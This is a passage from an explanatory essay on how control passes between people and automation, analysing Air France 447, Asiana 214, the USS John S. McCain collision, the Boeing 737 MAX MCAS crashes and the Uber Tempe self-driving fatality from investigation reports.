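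The NTSB mainly criticized the FAA for placing the helicopter route too close to the approach path and not acting on repeated warnings. A better handover between the controller and the crew would not have removed that hazard.

### Air France 447: two sticks

On older airliners and on Boeing's fly-by-wire models, the two pilots' control columns move together, so each can feel what the other is doing. The sidesticks on an Airbus are not linked, so if one pilot pulls, the other pilot's stick stays still.

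The computers therefore need a rule for combining two inputs, and they add them. If a full pull counts as +1 and a full push as −1, the aircraft responds to a full pull by one pilot and a half push by the other as a half pull (1 − 0.5 = 0.5). A full pull and a full push add up to zero, as if nobody were touching the controls. Two full pulls still count as one, because the computers cap the total at what a single stick can command. When both sticks move, lights flash and a voice calls out "dual input".

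A pilot can take sole control by holding down a red button on the stick. This cuts out the other stick, a voice announces "priority left" or "priority right", and a red light comes on in front of the pilot who has lost control. If both press their buttons, the last to press has control. If a pilot holds the button for 40 seconds, the other stick stays off after release, but the other pilot can still reactivate it by pressing its button. Either pilot can therefore take over from a colleague who is unwell or confused, but a confused colleague can immediately take control back.

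BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) covers Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, which started the accident sequence, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the computers rejected the inconsistent readings, disengaged the autopilot and autothrottle, and switched to alternate law, a flight-control mode with fewer protections.

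The pilots therefore had to start flying the aircraft themselves, at an altitude where they rarely did so, and at the same moment became responsible for preventing a stall, which the computers had done until then. The less experienced copilot, in the right-hand seat, pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the copilot on the left said he was taking the controls and pressed his priority button. The copilot on the right almost immediately took priority back without a word and kept flying, mostly with the nose up. In the last minute before the crash, which killed everyone on board, both copilots moved their sticks at the same time, and the one on the right finally told the other to take over.

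Pilots normally hand over control by saying phrases such as "you have the airplane" and "I have the airplane". Smithsonian Magazine's *The Verdict on Air France 447* finds no clear understanding between the two copilots about who was flying. The captain had not explicitly put either of them in charge before leaving the cockpit.

But confusion over the sticks probably didn't cause the stall. When the copilot on the left first took priority, the aircraft had already stalled and was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The lack of a link between the sticks may have mattered more in the first minute, when the copilot on the left could not feel his colleague pulling back. He had other evidence, including the climb on the instruments and a stall warning that sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Linked controls don't guarantee that a colleague will step in. The columns on the Colgan Air turboprop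 that crashed near Buffalo moved together, but the first officer did not stop the captain from pulling back.

Designers can now link the two pilots' sidesticks. In the Gulfstream G500, a business jet certified in 2018, motors make each stick follow the other.

### Asiana 214: a mode that let go of the speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The captain at the controls had flown the 777 for only 33 hours and was switching from the Airbus A320. The other pilot had 3,200 hours on the 777 but had only just qualified to instruct on it.

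To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set in the selection window. The crew had already set 3,000 feet there in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which, the NTSB explains, it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The pilot had not called out his selection of flight level change either, according to *Operational Factors*, a set of NTSB slides from the investigation.

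The autothrottle was still on, and the crew expected it to maintain their approach speed of 137 knots, but the speed fell to 103 knots. They noticed at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, and tried to climb away when they were below 100 feet. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

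HOLD is a sensible feature because it lets pilots change power temporarily without disengaging the autothrottle. NTSB investigator Roger Cox explains that pilots had to disengage it on older models. With HOLD, the autothrottle detects that a pilot is moving the levers and leaves the pilot's setting in place. It therefore can't reverse the pilot's command, as the 737-300's autothrottle could during take-off.

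The drawback is that a pilot can take over control of the speed without meaning to. The Asiana pilot wanted less power only for the moment, but under the autothrottle's logic the same hand movement left him in control of the speed from then on. A function that could "wake up" the autothrottle if the aircraft became too slow did not work in HOLD. An FAA test pilot had raised concerns about that gap in 2010 while testing the Boeing 787, which has similar logic.

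Pilots call this sequence the "FLCH trap", after the label on the flight level change button. AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) says the autothrottle disengaged, which is slightly wrong in the same way as the claim that Flight 401's autopilot had disengaged.

NTSB members disagreed over how much to blame the design. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that board member Robert Sumwalt cited an Asiana instructor who knew of at least three earlier cases of confusion, and other airlines that considered the mode poorly understood. Cox countered that Boeing had used the same logic on all its widebody aircraft since the early 1980s. Thirty years of service suggests that the design seldom causes fatal accidents. It is weaker evidence that pilots understood the mode, because HOLD causes no trouble as long as somebody is watching the airspeed.

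The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the approach, unintentionally deactivating automatic speed control and failing to monitor the speed. It said the complexity of the automation and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it contributed to the crash. It asked Boeing to warn pilots about this sequence in the manual and to develop a low-speed alert that accounts for the phase of flight.

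### The John S. McCain: a ship that never lost its steering

The crew could steer the destroyer USS John S. McCain from five stations. In normal conditions, a sailor at the helm console on the bridge both steered and set the speed. A second console beside it, the lee helm, could take over either task. The bridge had two more stations, and the fifth, called aft steering, was near the stern for emergencies. A touch-screen system had controlled the steering and engines since 2016.

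In computer-assisted mode, two sailors had to act before steering passed from one console to another. The Singaporean report, Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), explains that in backup manual mode, any station could take over steering without permission or even acknowledgement from the station that had it.

Written guidance made computer-assisted mode the normal steering mode, but the captain was using backup manual mode. He told investigators that it gave "more direct" communication with the steering and that other captains also preferred it in some situations, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019). He seems to have chosen a simpler connection to the rudders without considering the safeguard he was giving up.

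Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait at about 20 knots. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the throttles at the same time, and ordered the lee helm to take them over. The transfers below come from the timeline in the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

| Time | What moved | New holder |
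|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Steering | Lee helm |
| 05:20:47 | Port throttle | Lee helm |
| 05:22:04 | Starboard throttle | Lee helm |
| 05:23:01 | Steering | Aft steering |
| 05:23:16 | Steering | Helm |
| 05:23:27 | Steering | Aft steering |
| 05:23:58 | Collision with the tanker Alnic MC | |

The Navy's timeline describes the last of these as the fifth transfer of steering but lists only four.

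The captain of the John S. McCain had ordered the crew to transfer only throttle control to another console. When the wheel stopped responding, the helmsman reported a loss of steering, and the crew began the drill for a real failure. They switched to other steering units, announced the emergency and sent sailors to aft steering. The drill led to more transfers of control, although the crew only needed to take steering back at the helm. The Diplomat (2017) notes that the console with steering control was within arm's reach.

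A large red button on the bridge console would also have restored steering to the helm. Nobody pressed it, because the crew thought it sent control to aft steering, according to Professional Mariner. PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reproduces the NTSB's conclusion that pressing it would probably have prevented the collision.

Mismatched settings then turned a moment of confusion into a sharp turn to the left:

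- The helmsman had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder against the current. When steering moved to the lee helm, the rudders went to the centre, and the ship began to drift left.
- The throttles normally moved together, but the transfer separated them. When the captain ordered 10 knots, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept driving the ship round for more than a minute.
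- Aft steering took control while its console was set to 33 degrees of left rudder. The Navy blames the sailor there for not checking the setting first. The Singaporean report attributes it to a steering test, after which nobody had returned the rudder to the centre.

The tanker's bow tore a hole 28 feet across in the destroyer's side. Ten sailors died and 48 suffered injuries.

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which led to inadequate training and procedures. The written instructions on the bridge didn't explain how to transfer control between stations. Several sailors handling the controls were on loan from a cruiser with a different system, and the officer responsible for training standards lacked a general understanding of the transfer procedure. The 14 people on the bridge had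 slept an average of 4.9 hours, and the lee helmsman reported no sleep.

Even with the same consoles, better rest or a more experienced team might have prevented the collision. The captain had turned down advice to post a larger, more specialised team before entering the strait. But the NTSB found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely, and that backup manual mode had made the accidental transfer possible.

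### What the Navy changed

The most visible change was to the throttles. In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers, starting in the summer of 2020. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis said in a speech to naval engineers that when the Navy asked its crews about the bridge, the most common response was "just give us the throttles that we can use," according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). He also said that no particular Navy specification covered bridge design, so shipbuilders had a lot of say in it.

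The NTSB pointed out, according to Task & Purpose, that a sailor with two levers side by side can see and feel whether the engines match. Levers would probably have exposed the mismatched propellers, but they would not have shown who had the steering. Other NTSB recommendations address the steering problem more directly: to use computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, to write down the steps for shifting control between stations, and to make sailors demonstrate that they can do it.

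The Navy also introduced watch schedules that follow the body's daily rhythm, and ordered ships to broadcast their positions in heavy traffic so that merchant vessels can identify them.

Similar mix-ups continued on other ships. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes four scares in which the steering equipment had not failed. One ship left its pier with steering control still at the stern after tests the day before. When the bridge reported a failure, the sailor at the stern tried to take control, not realizing the stern already had it, and gave it up by working the switches. In another case, two ships were sailing close together to transfer supplies when someone at the stern of one mistook a ringing phone for the steering alarm and took control without permission. The fleet has more than 20 types of control console, so experience on one ship can mislead a sailor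 on another.

### What a sound handover needs

One handover at Überlingen went perfectly. About a minute before the collision, the Boeing's copilot gave control to the captain in order to go to the lavatory, and the captain confirmed it one second later. Both pilots knew who was flying before and after the exchange. Each of the other handovers lacked at least one of these elements.

| | Did the old holder offer control? | Did the new holder knowingly accept? | Did the settings match? | Could everyone see who had control? |
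|---|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, controller to TCAS | No, he did not know TCAS had acted | One crew obeyed TCAS, the other refused | Does not apply | The controller could not |
| Air France 447, between the copilots | No, one took control and the other took it back | No | No, the two wanted different things | Only from lights and voice messages |
| Asiana 214, autothrottle to pilot | Yes, but only by changing a label | No | No, the levers were at idle | Only from the label |
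| John S. McCain, helm to lee helm | No, any station could take the steering | No | No, neither rudder nor throttles | Nobody on the bridge realised |

A handover needs an offer so that control is not taken from someone who is still using it. On the John S. McCain, backup manual mode removed this protection because it let any console take control at any time. A handover also needs acceptance, so that control does not pass to someone who does not know they have it. On Asiana 214, the autothrottle stopped controlling the speed, and the pilot did not realise that he now had to. The person accepting must also be able to do the job, and the helicopter crew at Washington were not able to.

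Matching the settings keeps the handover from disturbing the ship or aircraft. The receiving console can copy the current rudder angle and throttle positions before it takes over, or block the transfer until somebody has matched them. Process engineers call this "bumpless transfer" and build it into ordinary controllers. On the McCain, it would have kept the rudder slightly to the right and both propellers at the same speed. Steering would still have gone to the wrong console, but the crew would have had more time to notice.

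Showing who or what has control is the best defence when the other three fail, because it lets a crew distinguish losing the equipment from losing only control of it, which can feel identical. In March 2024 the supply vessel Jack Edwards was approaching Georgetown, Guyana, with a fault in one of its two steering gears, and the chief mate was already struggling to hold course. A colleague went to a second console to start the thrusters, and control of the rudders and engines shifted there. According to NTSB's *Collision between Offshore Supply Vessel Jack Edwards and Cargo Vessel Julie C* (2025), the master worked out what had happened and pressed the emergency takeover button after 57 seconds. By then the vessel was crossing the path of a cargo ship, which hit it about a minute later.

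To take control on the Jack Edwards, a crew member normally pressed a button twice at the receiving console. The second press guarded against a stray touch, but the person losing control took no part in the transfer. The emergency button also needed only one person, and rightly so, because waiting for consent could be fatal if a colleague is unconscious or a console has frozen. TCAS instructions have to take precedence over the controller's for the same reason. A design therefore needs an ordinary handover that requires two people and an emergency one that requires only one. The emergency handover should be hard to trigger by accident and impossible for the others to miss. The Airbus priority button, with its voice message and red light, comes close to this, but on Air France 447 it could not settle which pilot ought to keep control.

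A handover is safest when the old holder keeps control until the new one has matched the settings and accepted, so that there are never two holders or none. But the old holder is sometimes the part that has failed. Air France 447's autopilot could not stay engaged until a pilot accepted control, because it no longer had a reliable airspeed, and a car that needs its driver to take over can have the same problem. Designers also have to decide what the equipment will do in the seconds before anyone responds.

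## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to today

In assessing its new 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds if software moved the tail by mistake. Two crews faced such movements, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people. On each flight, false readings from one sensor caused a function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots pulled it up.

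The pilots formally had authority over MCAS. They could interrupt it with a thumb switch on the control wheel, or cut it off with two switches between the seats. But the first crew did not know that MCAS existed, just as the SAS crew at Gottröra had not known about their thrust function. The second crew cut MCAS off, but could not undo the nose-down trim it had already applied.

### What MCAS was for

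The MAX is an update of the 737-800 with larger engines in redesigned casings. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash, explains that the new engines could make the control column too light to pull at high angles of attack. Certification rules do not allow the force needed to pull the column to decrease as an aircraft nears a stall, so Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the older model that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

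The control column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The tailplane, called the horizontal stabiliser, can also tilt. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser so they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. They do this with thumb switches that run an electric motor, or by turning a wheel beside their seats, which moves the stabiliser through cables. The stabiliser is much larger than the elevators, so it can overpower them if it is badly set.

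MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. If the measured angle of attack was too high, it used the electric motor to tilt the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5°. The stabiliser moved at 0.27° per second, so the full movement took a little over nine seconds. MCAS used the reading from only one angle-of-attack sensor, on the left or right side of the aircraft depending on which flight control computer was active for that flight. One faulty sensor could therefore trigger MCAS while the aircraft was flying normally.

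The thumb switch stopped MCAS immediately and could reverse the movement. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could activate again if the reading was still high. Boeing assumed the pilot would have fully restored the trim by then. MCAS would have activated only once if the pilot had never touched the switch, so the pilot's natural correction also allowed it to activate again.

Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. On other 737s, pulling back cuts the electrical signal for nose-down trim, which protects against a runaway trim motor. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling the aircraft towards a stall. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out that a pilot could not predict whether pulling back would help, because it stopped the autopilot's trim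 but not MCAS's. They class this as a mode error.

The control column moved the elevator and MCAS moved the stabilizer, so no rule gave one priority over the other. Both commands took effect, and the nose followed the stabilizer, the more powerful surface.

### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

Boeing originally limited each MCAS activation to 0.6° of stabiliser tilt. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, where the stabiliser must tilt further to have the same effect, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°. The stabiliser can tilt only 4.2° nose-down from level, so two uncorrected activations could tilt it fully nose-down.

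Partial corrections only delayed this. The pilots' electric trim moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. At one point on the first accident flight, eight seconds of trimming moved it 1.6°, a rate of 0.2° per second. At that rate, undoing a full MCAS activation takes 12.5 seconds.

Suppose the stabiliser starts at 5 on the cockpit scale, where each unit is one degree and 0 is fully nose-down. After each full activation, the pilot presses the switch for three seconds.

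| Event | Change | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 5.0 |
| First activation | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pilot trims | +0.6 | 3.1 |
| Second activation | −2.5 | 0.6 |
| Pilot trims | +0.6 | 1.2 |
| Third activation | −1.2 | 0 |

The whole sequence takes about 40 seconds. Under the original limit, the same three-second press would have undone each activation completely.

The elevators can hold the nose up only for the first part of this sequence. Certification rules allow an aircraft to require a two-handed pull of up to 75 pounds for a short time. On the first accident flight, the pull exceeded 100 pounds and the aircraft still went down.

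### Lion Air 610

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair company had miscalibrated the replacement, so it read about 21° too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which warns of a stall, vibrated throughout. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The first officer found the control column too heavy to hold, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. After MCAS had activated 12 times, the captain used the cutout switches, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

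The captain's written report mentioned a warning light and disagreements in airspeed and altitude, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. Mechanics in Jakarta therefore looked for a different fault and released the aircraft.

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on the morning of 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The captain called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which the first officer had trouble finding. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about ten seconds. The crew lowered the flaps again, which kept MCAS inactive, but later raised them without any recorded discussion. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed down.

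Over the next five minutes MCAS activated 21 times. The captain trimmed the nose back up each time and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He never told the first officer, who was busy with the checklist, that he was doing this. Then he asked the first officer to take over, who answered "I have control" six seconds later.

The stabiliser was at 5.4 units at that point. The table follows the last minute, using KNKT's timeline.

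| Seconds after the first officer took control | MCAS trims down for | First officer trims up for | Last reported position | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 | – |
| 21 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 3.4 | 65 lb |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 49 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

The recording ended 60 seconds after the handover, as the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. Everyone on board died.

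The handover met most of the standards for a sound one. The captain offered control, the first officer accepted it aloud, and the aircraft was in trim. But the captain didn't tell the first officer that repeated nose-up trim was keeping the aircraft in the air, and Lion Air's procedures did not require him to describe such problems. He may not have fully understood the problem himself. His column had been shaking for ten minutes, and the noise may have hidden the sound of the trim wheel turning.

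### Ethiopian 302

In November 2018 Boeing and the FAA warned airlines that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim. They told crews to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches.

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5° shortly after lift-off, while the right one stayed near 15°. The stick shaker started, and the crew engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, but it disconnected about half a minute later. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain pulled with more than 90 pounds of force.

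The first officer suggested using the cutout switches 13 seconds after MCAS's second activation began, and the captain agreed at once. MCAS's third command did not move the stabilizer.

The switches had also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic trim, but on the MAX either switch stopped the trim motor entirely. The stabiliser was now at a little over 2 units, compared with 5.6 at take-off, and the pilots could move it only by turning the trim wheel by hand.

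The first officer tried the trim wheel about a minute later and reported that it wasn't working. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft had exceeded its speed limit. At high speed, the air presses hard on a stabiliser that is out of trim, and pulling back on the column adds to the load. Easing the pull would have made the wheel easier to turn, but it would have let the nose drop.

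For another minute the captain held the nose up by force. He asked the first officer to pull with him and said it was not enough. The flight recorder then registered electric trim inputs from the pilots, which it does only when both cutout switches are back in their normal positions, so somebody had evidently restored power to the stabiliser motor. The pilots' inputs barely moved the stabiliser, and five seconds after those inputs ended, MCAS moved it from 2.3 units to 1. The aircraft dived into a field at about 500 knots, killing everyone on board.

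### The dispute over the crew

The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause (AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). American and French investigators then took the "highly unusual step" of publishing separate comments (Flightradar24, *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*).

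The NTSB (2023) objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human performance. It agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures and that the airline had not prepared them to do so. The French investigators pointed to poor crew coordination even before MCAS first activated. The Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor's failure on an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

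The criticism of the crew is partly justified. With less engine power, the aircraft would have flown more slowly and the trim wheel would have been easier to turn. If the pilots had held the thumb switch longer before using the cutout switches, they would have had less trim to undo by hand. But Boeing's warning mentioned only in a note that pilots could trim before using the cutout switches. This crew also found those switches far sooner than the Lion Air crew who survived.

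Three crews are known to have faced a false MCAS activation, and two of them crashed. The crew who landed safely had a third pilot watching in the cockpit. Their flight showed that recovery was possible, but Boeing's design depended on ordinary crews recovering almost every time.

### How certification missed it

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", meaning it could reduce the crew's control or increase their workload. Only the two more serious ratings, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", required Boeing to trace the effects of each component failure and calculate how failures could combine.

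The rating was based on simulator tests in which engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The tests covered 0.6° of movement but not 2.5°, and they did not reproduce a sensor failure, which would also have set off the stick shaker and made the instruments disagree. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single activation because they expected pilots to trim each one out.

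The three-second assumption came from FAA guidance. The captain of Flight 610 responded within two seconds by pulling on the column, but he did not use the trim switch until the first activation had run for ten seconds. The crew of the previous flight took three minutes and 40 seconds to reach for the cutout switches. So pilots reacted roughly as soon as Boeing had assumed, but did not do what it expected. KNKT found the pilots' behaviour understandable because they were reacting to a heavy column, not to MCAS, which they had never heard of.

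The rating also made a single sensor acceptable. The limit was one in 100,000 flight hours for a "major" failure and one in 10 million for a "hazardous" one. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations in more than 240 million hours of 737 flying, mostly from faulty angle-of-attack sensors. That is about one in 10 million hours, so the sensor easily met the first limit and was close to the second. KNKT estimated a higher rate for the MAX alone, but based it on a single failure. A stricter numerical limit might not have ruled out the single sensor. Tracing the effects of a bad reading in the cockpit would probably have revealed more.

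When Boeing raised MCAS's limit, it told the FAA's flight-test staff but didn't update the written safety assessment of the stabiliser. The FAA's flight-control specialists may never have learned of the change.

Pilots did not learn of MCAS because Boeing proposed in March 2016 to leave it out of the crew manual and the list of differences from the older model, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that an existing procedure covered its failure. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements about how widely MCAS could operate. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

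Boeing intended every MAX to display a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. By mistake, the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to fix it in 2020. Lion Air had not bought the gauge. The message could have led the mechanics in Jakarta to the sensor, although it would not have named MCAS.

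### Wrong, strong and silent

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024) treat the crashes as examples of a general danger, which is that automation acts on a model of the world and cannot detect when that model is wrong. In MCAS's model, the aircraft was close to a stall, so lowering the nose was the right response.

Such automation is "wrong" when its model does not match reality. It is "strong" when it has the authority to act on the model anyway, and "silent" when people can't easily see what it is doing or what it will do next. It may also be difficult to direct, so that people who notice the problem have no good way to correct it. The second crew, for example, had to choose between a wheel that would not turn and a motor that reactivated MCAS.

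The rival view is that Boeing made an ordinary engineering mistake with a standard remedy. Engineers have long known not to let a single sensor control something dangerous. The left and right sensors differed by about 21° on the Lion Air flight and by 59° on the Ethiopian one, so even a simple comparison of the two would have kept MCAS from activating on either flight.

Avoiding dependence on a single sensor is the most useful lesson for anyone designing another system like MCAS, but it does not explain why competent engineers and regulators accepted one sensor. They counted on the pilots as the backup without giving them the knowledge or controls they needed. Dekker and Woods explain this better, arguing that engineers tend to count only the software as "the automation" and leave out its sensors, its alerts and the people supervising it. Under that definition, MCAS did not fail, because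 it did what its designers specified.

Extra sensors do not remove the danger either, as Qantas 72 and the Lufthansa flight from Bilbao showed.

The broader account also has weaknesses. "Wrong, strong and silent" fits so many accidents that it does little to help designers decide which system to worry about first. Dekker and Woods also write that MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than pilots could counter with the electric switches. It did move faster, but the switches interrupted it, and it was strong mainly because it kept reactivating. The Lion Air captain used the switches to undo its movements 21 times.

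### What Boeing and the regulators changed

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA let it return to service in November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had redesigned MCAS in three ways:

- It compares both sensors and activates only if they agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
- Its total movement stays small enough for a pilot to overcome with the column alone.

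Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is right. That is enough for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly safely with MCAS switched off. The third change still matters if both sensors are wrong in the same way. It also makes true the assumption in Boeing's original assessment that a pilot could control the aircraft by pulling back on the control column.

Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement message work on every MAX and added a description of MCAS to the manuals. The FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again, a requirement Boeing had designed MCAS to avoid.

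In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The crew's manual must describe the system and what to do if it goes wrong. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating approval of a critical design feature to that manufacturer. The law ordered new rules requiring manufacturers of modified airliners to use realistic pilot response times and to update their safety assessments whenever the design changes significantly.

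In a further law in December 2022, Congress exempted two more versions of the aircraft, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, from a new standard for cockpit alerts, but required a third source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other measurements, and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker warning. Airlines must add both to older MAX aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification. The FAA had not certified the MAX 10 by the end of 2025, so the deadline cannot fall before the end of 2028. Many of the MAX aircraft flying in 2026 may therefore still lack a way to silence a false warning.

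In 2019 the FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for newly built MAX aircraft from Boeing. In September 2025 it let the company resume issuing some of these certificates.

The FAA's broader rule on safety assessments took effect in September 2024. It sets common standards for critical systems and limits the risk from failures that can stay hidden until a second one occurs. That limit would have done little about MCAS, whose effects appeared as soon as the flaps came up. The depth of an assessment still depends on how severe the manufacturer expects a failure to be, which for a system like MCAS depends on how the manufacturer expects pilots to respond. The 2020 law addresses this more directly by requiring realistic response times, but the requirement will work only if manufacturers test ordinary crews with all the alarms and false readings of a real failure.

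## Road vehicles and AI agents, 2016 to 2026

Boeing could assume that a trained crew was watching its software. But a driver needs only an ordinary licence to supervise a car that steers itself, and nobody needs any qualification to give work to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user. Both systems still rely on the person to notice trouble and step in.

In May 2016 a Tesla drove under a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's Autopilot system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During that time the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds, despite 13 warnings, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents. He had used the system regularly for months and posted videos praising it.

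### Tempe: the safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

Volvo sells this model with a system that warns of a collision and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians. Uber's car switched that system off whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two reasons. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car's brake module could not assign priority if both systems commanded braking. A nuclear engineer would have added a priority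 module instead of switching one system off.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if it called for very hard or very sudden braking. It then held off braking for one second so that it could confirm the danger or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

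| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and starts the one-second delay | |
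| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or moving along a lane, although she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

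Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's path and speed. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a test in Britain with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, the car also avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than the loss of Volvo's system. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking immediately at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber had limited how quickly the software could increase the braking, and under that limit the car would still have hit at about 30 mph or more.

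The delay was partly meant to let the operator take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* quotes the investigators' preliminary report: "The system is not designed to alert the operator." The final report shows that an alert did sound 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert at the start of the delay would probably have come too late for someone who was looking down. In Volvo's simulation, the carmaker's warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, which might have given her enough time to react.

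### What the operator could have done

Vasquez had full authority over the car. Touching the brake or turning the wheel would have disengaged the software immediately. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Vasquez spent about a third of the drive looking towards the bottom of the centre console, and looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at work messages on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

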